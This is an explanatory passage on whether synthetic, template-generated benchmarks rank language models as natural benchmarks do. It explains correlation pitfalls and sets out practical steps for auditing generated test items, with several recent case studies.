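Scores on the template-generated bAbI tasks did not match scores on SQuAD. On many bAbI tasks, an approach either got nearly everything right or did little better than guessing. A developer who relied on bAbI could easily have missed the main advance of the period, pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text before it sees the task. On SQuAD, the ten approaches without pre-training scored at most 73.0%, while even the smaller BERT model, which was pre-trained, scored 81.5%.

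Liu and colleagues then built two generated tests to find out what makes scores on such tests agree with scores on natural questions. In the first, each passage is 150 random words. To make the question, they took the words around the answer, replaced some with related words, shuffled them and dropped others. The approaches without pre-training ranked much as they did on SQuAD, but pre-training did not improve scores on this test.

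The second test strings together facts from the database Wikidata, such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur", and asks for a missing part of one of them. The question may use different names for the same things, such as "The River City" for Decatur. All the approaches ranked much as they did on SQuAD, with and without pre-training. When the researchers removed the alternative names, every approach scored almost perfectly. A test without natural sentences can therefore rank approaches much as natural questions do, provided it shares some requirement with those questions.

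Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Dyna-bAbI*, rewrote the bAbI generator. In the original, one task is about tracking an object that someone carries and another is about working out whom a pronoun refers to. The new test questions combine such elements, while the models still train on the separate tasks. The researchers also discarded many of the easier draws, because most randomly generated questions needed only one or two facts from the story. These are the results for seven tasks and two of the models:

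| | BiDAF, no pre-training (%) | RoBERTa, pre-trained (%) | r with SQuAD | τ with SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.98 | 99.98 | −0.40 to 0.08 | −0.35 to 0.03 |
| Combined tasks | 30.5 | 57.7 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The ranges in the first row cover the individual tasks. Tamari and colleagues credit the improvement to the new combinations, but much of it may come from making the test harder. When every model scores close to 100%, the test hardly ranks them, which leaves little to compare with their ranking on natural problems. In a milder version that combined only two tasks, BiDAF scored 97.2% and RoBERTa 98.7%, and τ was 0.51. Separating the two explanations would require a test that was equally hard but had no new combinations.

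### Tests of combining familiar parts

A later comparison concerned the skill that COGS tests, which is understanding new combinations of familiar words and structures. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, trained six approaches on four datasets. Rules generated two of these, COGS and SCAN, and people wrote the questions in the other two, GeoQuery and Spider. The researchers divided each dataset into training and test questions in several ways, for example by putting the longest examples in the test. This gave 18 splits, which they compared using τ:

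| Splits compared | Average τ | Pairs of approaches in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 0.54 | 77% |
| Both generated | 0.22 | 61% |
| One of each | 0.19 | 60% |

The last column can be calculated from τ if there are no ties. Two approaches ranked in the same order on a natural split and a generated split only slightly more than half the time.

Some disagreement is unavoidable because training involves chance. When Sun and colleagues retrained the approaches with different random starting points, a split's ranking correlated with its earlier ranking at an average τ of 0.76. They treat this as an upper limit for agreement between different splits. The 0.19 is too far below that limit for chance in training to be the main explanation.

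Testing the same aspect of the skill did not help much either. When all four datasets used longer examples for testing than for training, the average τ between them was only 0.16.

The averages reflect SCAN more than generated tests in general, though. SCAN, a tiny language of commands such as "turn left after jump twice", supplied eight of the 18 splits, so it is involved in 44 of the 45 comparisons between generated splits and 64 of the 80 between a generated and a natural one. COGS, the other generated dataset, had the highest average agreement of the four datasets with the others (0.36).

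Very low scores probably made the problem worse. On one SCAN split, the pre-trained model T5 scored 95.0% and the other five approaches scored between 0.0% and 0.4%. The order of those five is practically meaningless, yet it accounts for 10 of the 15 pairs that determine τ. Sun and colleagues checked whether very high or low scores were distorting their results and found no relationship between average score and concurrence. But the average on this split is 16%, which doesn't look unusually low, so they could easily have missed the problem.

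### Pictures and tables

More encouraging results come from tests of multimodal models, which answer questions about images. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Task Me Anything*, wrote generators that fill templates such as "How many telephones are there in the image?" and work out the answer from a record of the image's contents. The images are annotated photographs, grids of pasted objects, or computer-rendered scenes of objects on a table. The correlations between the scores of 18 models were:

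| Images compared | r |
|---|---|
| Photographs and grids | 0.85 |
| Photographs and tabletop scenes | 0.79 |
| Grids and tabletop scenes | 0.99 |

The grids agreed better with photographs than the more realistic tabletop scenes did, but the difference could easily be chance. With only 18 models, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.64 to 0.94 for the grids and from 0.51 to 0.92 for the tabletop scenes. Both artificial kinds of image use the same collection of 3D objects, which probably helps explain why they agree almost perfectly with each other.

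The questions about photographs also came from templates, so the comparison supports using artificial images in place of photographs. It isn't evidence that template questions can replace the questions people ask. A separate comparison in the same study gives some evidence that they can. Models' scores on the whole generated test had an average correlation of 0.77 with their scores on other published benchmarks.

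Lei, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported an even higher correlation in *S3Eval*. They gave language models a table of random words, numbers and dates and a query in SQL, a language for searching databases. The models had to return what the query would find. Their scores correlated with those on WikiTableQuestions, a set of human-written questions about tables, with an r of 0.991 and a τ of 0.936.

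For this comparison, Lei and colleagues used SQL versions of the questions in WikiTableQuestions, rather than random queries, to make the two tests about equally difficult. Both tests therefore required much the same operations in much the same proportions. The result is good evidence that formal wording and meaningless tables need not change a ranking. It does not show whether queries drawn at random by the generator would also have preserved the ranking. This matters because generated tests often go wrong in the choice of problems.

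Lei and colleagues also investigated whether training could inflate the score. They trained StarCoder-1B, a small model that couldn't do the task, on a million generated examples. Its accuracy then dropped substantially when the tables were new, and again when the queries came from new templates. The model had mostly learned the examples it trained on, so a higher score would not have meant an equal gain in general skill. Lei and colleagues could detect this using only new templates and tables, without natural problems.

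### Long documents

Generators are especially attractive for testing how models handle long documents, because people can't easily write and check questions about hundreds of pages of text. A popular test called "needle in a haystack" hides one piece of information in a long text and asks the model to find it. Lei and colleagues consider this too simple to represent real uses. HELMET, a 2024 collection of long-document tests, found that scores on simple retrieval tasks poorly predict scores on practical ones. This is unsurprising, since summarising a contract requires combining many passages, none of which stands out.

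Evaluators can make the table test as long as they like, and it is harder than finding a needle. A version of GPT-4 that could read about 32,000 tokens scored 68.4% on inputs shorter than 4,000 tokens and 43.0% on inputs of 4,000 to 40,000. GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped from 39.9% to 16.2%. These models are old, but the drops illustrate a gap in the evidence, because the agreement with natural benchmarks came from inputs that averaged about 1,200 tokens. Models may rank differently on long tables than on short ones, so evaluators have to check the agreement again at the lengths they care about. Newer collections such as Oolong (2025) make this easier by including both synthetic tasks and tasks about real text.

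### Questions that language models write from documents

Another method uses a language model instead of templates to generate questions and answers from a passage. The wording varies more, but the answers are not guaranteed to be correct.

*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) compared such questions with human-written ones about the same passages, using 12 datasets and 13 models. When a mixture of five models wrote the questions, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the tested models was 0.91 in multiple-choice form but only 0.61 in open-ended form. The human questions were not entirely natural either, because a language model had rewritten most of them to make sense without the passage and had added wrong options.

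Absolute accuracy agreed less well, with an r of 0.74 for multiple-choice questions. The correlation ranged from 0.28 when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the questions to 0.82 when Llama-4-Maverick did. GPT-4.1-mini's questions were so easy that every model scored close to 100%. Longer questions also tended to be easier, perhaps because the extra detail gave away part of the answer.

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, studied systems that search a collection of documents and then answer from what they find. GPT-4o wrote the test questions. When the researchers varied the search settings, these questions and human ones ranked the settings similarly on most measures. When they varied the language model that wrote the answers, the rankings often had little in common, and some were partly reversed. They suspect that the two sets of questions demanded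 different things and that GPT-4o's style favoured certain models.

The comparison covered only four search settings and at most five answering models, so these results are uncertain. Two random orderings of four settings would match perfectly one time in 24. On a measure of the retrieved text's relevance, every setting scored high on the generated questions, since the best-matching passage was usually enough. On most of the human question sets, the setting that retrieved only one passage scored lower than the others. A developer who used only the generated questions would therefore have underestimated the benefit of retrieving more passages.

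### How a high correlation can mislead

Suppose each score is the sum of general ability and a skill that only that test requires, and the two skills are unrelated. If general ability accounts for 80% of the variance in both sets of scores, the two sets correlate at 0.80, even though the tests share no specific skill. Correlations between scores on artificial images and scores on photographs are about this large.

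The range of systems matters as well. The 20 approaches that Liu and colleagues assembled included ten with pre-training and ten without. Imagine a test that always puts the pre-trained ones first but orders the systems within each group at random. Of the 190 possible pairs, 100 consist of one approach from each group, and the test gets all of these right. The other 90 cancel out on average, so

τ = 100/190 ≈ 0.53

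The two-task version of the new bAbI test reached almost exactly this value (0.51), so it may have measured little beyond pre-training. The seven-task version reached 0.78, which is possible only if it also agreed with SQuAD within the groups, with a τ of at least about 0.5. Agreement among the pre-trained models could still be far lower than 0.78, which matters to someone choosing between two good ones.

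Lei and colleagues also report that scores on their table test rise and fall with scores on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and on HumanEval, a programming test. They take this as evidence that the test is a good stand-in for general reasoning. The correlation with HumanEval also weakens the case that the test measures a skill specific to tables, since writing Python functions doesn't involve reading tables.

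### How a low correlation can mislead

With few systems, a small change in one ranking can change τ a lot. Six systems make 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in one ranking changes τ by 0.13. Two of the six may well have scores so close that rerunning the test would swap them.

Filtering can also distort a ranking. ReCoRD, a test that blanks out words in news text, leaves out every question that a strong model of the time answered correctly. Liu and colleagues found that it ranked approaches stronger than that model much as SQuAD did, but it ranked the weaker approaches differently, which did badly on the remaining questions. A generated test could have the same problem if its author keeps only the questions that one model gets wrong.

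Random error in the scores also lowers correlations. The reliability R of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between systems. Random errors spread the scores out but don't make the two sets rise and fall together, so they reduce the correlation by a predictable amount, called attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(R₁ × R₂)

Suppose that a group of models have true accuracies of around 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A generated test of 400 independent questions adds sampling error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so its reliability is 3² / (3² + 1.5²) = 0.8. A natural test of 100 questions adds an error of 3 points, so its reliability is 0.5. Even if both tests measure exactly the same skill, the expected correlation is only

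√(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.63

Generating more questions raises the limit on the correlation only a little. An unlimited supply would raise the generated test's reliability to 1, but the limit would still be √0.5, or 0.71, because the natural test is so short. Using a more varied group of models raises the limit more. If true accuracies averaged 75% with a standard deviation of 12 points, the limit for the same two tests would be about 0.93. The choice of models may therefore explain part of the difference between high and low correlations in the literature.

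An evaluator can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation. With these reliabilities, an observed r of 0.50 gives an estimate of about 0.79. The estimate is rough when there are few models, and can exceed 1. The formula applies to Pearson's r, so it can't correct the τ values from Sun and colleagues, although their retraining experiment serves a similar purpose.

### Separating a shared skill from general ability

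One way to find out whether two tests share more than general ability is to add a third test that reflects general ability but doesn't require the skill in question. The partial correlation estimates how closely the first two would agree among models with equal scores on the third. If x is the generated test, y the natural test and g the third test, then

partial r = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

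Suppose the generated and natural tests both correlate at 0.90 with the third test. If they correlate at 0.85 with each other, their partial correlation is only 0.21, so general ability explains most of their agreement. If they correlate at 0.95, the partial correlation is 0.74, which suggests that they share something beyond general ability. Small differences between high correlations therefore change the result a lot, and 18 models are too few to measure them precisely. Errors in the third test also leave some general ability uncorrected, which can make the shared skill look more important than it is.

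A simpler check, for discriminant validity, is whether scores on generated arithmetic problems agree better with scores on natural arithmetic problems than with scores on natural reading questions.

Stronger evidence would come from training a model and comparing its scores before and after, which removes most of the differences in general ability that complicate comparisons between models. A researcher could train a model on natural arithmetic problems and see whether its score on generated ones rises more than its scores on unrelated tests. A second experiment would train the model on generated problems and test it on natural ones, as REASONING GYM did with mixed results. Both experiments are needed because scores on a generated test might rise when the skill improves, but also after practice that improves nothing else.

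## How to audit generated items

An audit should start with automated checks and end with human review. Each repair to a generator changes its questions, so anyone who reviewed them before the repair has to review them again.

| Step | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the generator automatically | Impossible draws, extra solutions, lopsided answers | Faults that nobody thought to test for |
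| 2. Write a second solver that reads only the displayed text | Wrong answer keys, text that doesn't match the stored problem | Mistakes that both programmers make |
| 3. Give the scorer deliberately wrong answers, along with right ones in unusual forms | Scorers that are too lenient or too strict | Wrong answer keys |
| 4. Have people solve items without the key | Ambiguous questions, missing information | Rare cases, gaps that common sense fills |
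| 5. Review items that strong models miss | Wrong keys and unfair questions | Errors that the models share with the key |
| 6. Have people rate the wording | Clumsy or implausible text | Whether the wording affects scores |
| 7. Compare the items with their sources | Shifts in numbers, length and difficulty | Faults that the sources already had |

### Checks that a program can run

A program can check every combination of values in a small template, such as the pencil template, which has only 879. It can confirm that each answer is a positive whole number and that no question contains "1 pencils". These tests would still pass if the answer rule added the gift instead of subtracting it, because the wrong answer, 57, is also a positive whole number. For puzzles, this stage also includes searching for a second solution and running the prompt-only baselines.

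Someone who has not read the generator's code should write the second solver, and its only input should be the text given to a model. A solver that read the generator's internal data would have reproduced the wrong keys in Reasoning Gym's calendar task. When the two programs give different answers, a person has to work through the question to find out which is wrong. Matching answers can also be wrong if both programs make the same mistake, such as omitting a rule about syllogisms.

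The scorer needs its own tests, with responses whose correct marks are obvious. For Maya's question, where the answer is 39, they could include these:

| Response | Correct mark | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Maya has 39 left out of 48 | Right | The scorer reads only the last number |
| 39.0 | Right | The scorer compares text instead of numbers |
| 57 | Wrong | The scorer accepts any number |
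| It is either 39 or 57 | Wrong | The scorer accepts the key anywhere in the response |
| An empty response | Wrong | The scorer treats a missing answer as correct |

Submitting a wrong answer, such as "False", would have shown that the Game of Life scorer accepts any text. The tester has to know the right answer independently, because the stored key may be wrong.

### How many items to inspect

Suppose that a share p of a generator's instances are defective and someone inspects n independent random draws. The chance of finding no defects is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see how large p could be without making a clean sample very surprising, set this chance to 5%:

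(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n instances contains no defects, the inspector can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 1% for 300 instances and 5% for 60. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

This calculation assumes that the inspector notices every defect in the sample. If the inspector notices only a share s of them, the limit rises to 3/(sn). An inspector who notices half of them needs 600 clean instances to support the same 1% limit.

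The limit also applies to the test as a whole, not to each template. Suppose a test has 100 templates, and 20 of them contain a branch (a path through the code that handles a particular case) that runs 5% of the time and always produces a bad question. The overall defect rate is 1%. An inspector who reads three instances of every template will miss the bad branch in any one of the 20 with probability

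0.95³ ≈ 0.86

The 300 instances will therefore expose about three of the bad branches and leave about 17 undiscovered. Reading 60 instances of a template reduces the chance of missing its bad branch to 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05, but doing this for all 100 templates means reading 6,000 questions.

Listing the branches and making the generator produce an instance of each takes much less work. If the templates have four branches on average, 400 questions cover all of them and will reveal every branch that always fails. If a branch fails only half the time, five instances of it will reveal the fault with probability 0.97.

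Some special cases have no separate branch in the code. Three random draws from the pencil template have an 89% chance of missing the "1 pencils" error, but an inspector who always tries the smallest and largest value of each slot will find it at once. An audit should therefore start with the template, including its branches and special cases, and then use random instances to look for unexpected faults.

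### People who solve items without the key

Reviewers should write down their own answer, and any assumption they had to make, before they see the key. At least two people should solve each item, because one person's reading may be unusual.

Agreement between reviewers is easy to misread when defects are rare. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo et al., 2026), language models wrote 16,669 test questions, and two people checked a sample for fatal flaws. They agreed on 97.3% of the 146 questions both had fully rated, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.32.

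Both figures are correct, and the counts behind them explain why. An agreement of 97.3% means that the raters disagreed on four questions. At least one rater flagged five questions, so they must have agreed on only one flaw:

| Judgement | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both raters saw a fatal flaw | 1 |
| Only one rater saw a fatal flaw | 4 |
| Neither rater saw a fatal flaw | 141 |

Alpha compares the actual disagreement with what chance would produce:

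α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The raters raised six flags in 292 judgements. If those flags had fallen at random, the raters would have disagreed on about 5.9 questions. They disagreed on 4, so alpha is 1 − 4/5.9, or 0.32. Nearly all their agreement was on questions that neither rater flagged.

An alpha based on so few flaws is also very unstable. It would have been 0.56 if the raters had agreed on one more of the disputed flaws, and about zero if they had not agreed on the one flaw they both flagged. An audit should therefore publish the counts and settle each disputed flag by examining the question.

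The counts also suggest that a single rater can miss many flaws. If each rater had raised three flags, with one in common, each would have caught only a third of what the other caught. If all the flags were justified, a limit of 3/n based on one such rater would rise to about 9/n.

The same raters scored ambiguity from 1 to 5, and alpha for those scores was −0.88, which is worse than chance. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low agreement on such scales to raters using them differently and to scores bunching near the top. A more concrete task, such as listing every answer the question allows, would probably work better.

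### Items that strong models miss

When a strong model's answer differs from the key, the key may be wrong. Reviewing only those items saves expert time, but it misses items where the model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 30 wrong keys. A strong model solves 90% of the other 970. It gives the true answer to 20 of the 30 faulty questions and the same wrong answer as the key to the other ten. The model appears to miss 117 questions, 97 sound and 20 faulty. Reviewing these finds 20 wrong keys, while a random sample of the same size would find three or four. But the ten shared errors remain, and correcting only the other 20 biases the score:

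| Scoring | Model's score |
|---|---|
| With all 30 wrong keys | 88.3% |
| With all 30 keys corrected | 89.3% |
| With only the 20 keys it disagreed with corrected | 90.3% |

If auditors review only the items on which a model was marked wrong, they restore every mark it unfairly lost but remove none that it unfairly gained. Its score is then too high by as much as it was previously too low. The review also favours that model over others whose answers were not used to select the items.

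The remedy is to review a random sample as well. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, did this for 1,854 multiple-choice questions that language models had written from textbooks. An expert in each field solved about 10% of the questions chosen at random, plus a sample of those that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had answered incorrectly. They found these wrong keys:

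| Subject | Random sample | Questions that a strong model missed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 of 100 | 1 of 15 |
| Corporate finance | 0 of 80 | 0 of 47 |
| Personal finance | 0 of 22 | 1 of 26 |

The random sample is especially important here because the same two models wrote and verified the questions. A mistake that both models made could easily end up in the answer key and go unnoticed when they took the test.

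A small sample without errors rules out little. In personal finance, finding no errors in 22 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%, and the other sample did find a wrong key. Islam and colleagues say their error rates compare favourably with published estimates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. For machine learning, that claim is premature, because 3 errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

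The review took 118 expert hours, or about 24 minutes per question. At that speed, checking 300 questions would take 120 hours, and if all of them were sound, the expert could only conclude that the error rate was below about 1%. Generating all 1,854 questions cost about $515 in model use. Pencil questions take far less time to check, but for difficult material the review time is a strong reason to choose branches deliberately instead of reading more random instances.

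A reviewer who finds a pattern in the errors should search the remaining questions for it. In the random machine-learning sample, for example, all three wrong keys involved a missing or misapplied constant or scaling factor in a theorem.

### Errors that a model has learned

Shared errors can be a much larger problem than in the invented example. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters and invoices. A review of every document found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong (Larson and Leach, 2026, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*). Yet the best published model agrees with the labels on 98.8% of the test documents.

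If the 40,000 test documents have the same error rate as the whole collection, about 4,200 of their labels are wrong. The model's answers differ from only about 480 labels. Even if all 480 of those labels were wrong, the model would have reproduced some 3,700 other errors, almost 90% of the total. Many automatic searches for wrong labels look for items where a trained model's answer differs from the label, so a search that used this model would greatly underestimate the errors here.

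Models can learn errors that follow a pattern, and the error rate in RVL-CDIP varies by document type, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Memorisation may also have helped the models, because 35.2% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data.

A faulty generator's errors are even more regular, so a model that has never trained on the generator's output is more useful for finding them, unless it has learned the same errors elsewhere.

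The original release of RVL-CDIP didn't define its categories, so Larson and Leach had to supply criteria for counting errors. Auditors of generated items need written criteria too. For example, they cannot count the wrong answer keys among the NoOp questions until they decide whether the total should include bread that the buyers might give away.

### Wording and source items

Blind ratings of the wording need only a few items per template, because clumsy phrasing in a template appears in every item generated from it. If a template sounds odd, the evaluator can rewrite some of its items without changing their content and test models on both versions.

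If a template came from an existing question, the evaluator should put the original values back in and check that the template accepts them and reproduces the original text and answer. This check would have revealed that the toy template in GSM-Symbolic could not generate its own source question. The evaluator should then compare the generated items with the source on the size of the numbers, the length of the text and the number of steps. If the items have no source, the evaluator can compare them with natural problems that need the same skill.

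### The audit of DecisionPivot

These steps can give very different results for the same items, as a test from October 2026 shows. In *DecisionPivot*, Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026) wrote 13 generators to test decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers. Each generator supplied 600 items. Most items come in groups that differ in one decisive detail. In one pair, a shopper wants a product that costs less than 500.84 Swedish kronor including shipping, and the price before shipping is 476.80. The product qualifies if shipping is 24.03, which makes the total 500.83, but not if shipping is 24.05. A model gets credit for the pair only if it answers both items correctly, so a model that always answers "yes" gets no credit.

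The answer keys passed every check. For each generator, a researcher who had not read its code wrote a separate solver, whose answers matched all 600 keys. Two AI reviewers also answered 65 items from the first version without seeing the keys, and both got every one right.

The separate solvers are the main evidence for the keys, because the 65 matches are weak evidence about any single generator. If the items were a random sample, the matches limit the overall rate of wrong keys to about 4.6%. But there are only five items per generator, and five correct keys are compatible with an error rate of up to 45% in that generator.

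The same two reviewers rated between 53 and 55 of the 65 items as only partly natural and called two potentially ambiguous. Zhuang and colleagues revised ten of the 13 generators because of problems with wording, consistency or shortcuts, none of which changed an intended answer. One generator had written "exactly 1 ERROR entries". Another had produced policies that approved a request because consent was missing. A third didn't specify how to count the days between two dates. A solver can match the answer key on such a question by counting the days the same way as the generator, so a match doesn't prove that the text determines the answer.

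Some shortcuts remain in the revised version:

| Question | Incomplete method | Items correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this call to a software tool valid for the user's request? | Check the call's format and ignore the request | 91.7% | 50% |
| Does an edit to a contract change the answer in this case? | Ignore the facts of the case | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Can this room booking be confirmed? (easiest level) | Say yes if the room is exactly full | 66.5% | 50% |

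When items are scored by group, the contract shortcut solves only 1 of 201 complete groups. Group scoring is much less effective against the tool-call shortcut, a format check that gets about 50 of the 600 items wrong. Those errors affect at most 50 of the 300 pairs, so the check still solves at least 83% of the pairs. A high score on the tool-call items is therefore weak evidence that a model compares the call with what the user asked for.

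Prompt-only baselines did not detect that format checking could be a shortcut on the tool-call items. A classifier that used only the words in these items got 52.7% right, barely above chance. Checking the format takes real work, but only part of the work the question was meant to require. To find such shortcuts, an auditor can write a solver for each incomplete method that a model might plausibly use.

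Zhuang and colleagues also tested whether the unnatural wording mattered, using the first version of the items. When they gave 11 models more natural wording, between 5.8% and 20.7% of each model's answers changed. But gains and losses largely cancelled out, so no model's accuracy on complete groups changed by more than 2.2 percentage points. Three of the models had been run twice on the original wording and gave the same answers both times, so the rewording, not random variation, must have changed their answers.

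The artificial wording had little effect on overall scores, but it affected which questions a model got right. This makes the test safer for comparing models than for studying a model's individual mistakes. A small average change could also hide larger changes on particular generators.

Revising the ten generators hardly affected the ranking either. Across 20 model configurations, the rankings before and after had a Spearman correlation of 0.986, and changes in accuracy on complete groups ranged from −2.3 to +4.2 points. The researchers then drew 4,200 new items from seven of the generators, and the rankings of 34 models on these items correlated at 0.994 with those on the original items. The models' scores on complete groups range from below 4% to almost 87%, which makes such high correlations less surprising. Because the new items came from the same code, they could show that the results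 were repeatable but not that the generators were well designed.

Zhuang and colleagues wrote the test and also developed the two decision models with the highest scores on its generated items. They acknowledge this and call for independent evaluation. Their dual role is a minor concern for the answer keys, which anyone can recompute, but a greater one for the choice of problems.

### When the audit is faulty

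Code written for an audit can have bugs, and a bug can produce a falsely reassuring result. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found several bugs in their own work on five safety tests. They had measured how much scores changed when they edited each question, both in ways that should not affect the answer, such as changing the format, and in ways that targeted what the test was meant to measure.

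One formatting edit was meant to change how the answer options were labelled. The researchers updated the older code that built the prompts, but their new scorer built its own prompts without the edit. On two of the tests, TruthfulQA and BBQ, every supposedly edited prompt was identical to the original. A check of the older code, however, found only 0.2% and 1.8% of the prompts unchanged. Anyone who saw only the final scores could have concluded that formatting did not affect the models.

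Another bug appeared during the repairs. For ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise toxic text, the new scorer compared the probabilities of two possible answers but searched only the model's 50 most probable tokens. On most questions, neither answer was among them, so the scorer treated both as impossible and defaulted to the more common answer. As a result, edits to format and meaning had exactly zero effect, while edits to the toxic content appeared to have an effect of 0.2, which looked like the result of a valid test. Li and colleagues discovered the bug only when they inspected the probabilities for individual questions.

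An older scorer failed to extract an answer from 56% of one model's responses to TruthfulQA and marked all of those responses wrong. With that scorer, formatting changes could alter the score by making answers easier or harder to extract.

This was a single study of two small models, with 200 questions per test, so it shows that such failures happen but not how common they are. Still, the precautions take little effort. Auditors should compare the exact prompts that reach the model before and after an edit, and report how many responses the scorer could not read. They should also look at raw outputs after every repair and keep a test that would fail if the old bug returned.

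Auditors can also plant known defects to estimate how many the audit catches. Suppose they secretly change the keys of 20 items and the reviewers notice 16. The reviewers then catch an estimated 80% of wrong keys, so finding none in 300 items limits the rate of wrong keys to about 1.25%, instead of the 1% that would apply if they caught every one. As Li and colleagues point out, auditors need to know which faults to plant. Real defects may be harder to spot than planted ones, in which case even 1.25% would be too low.
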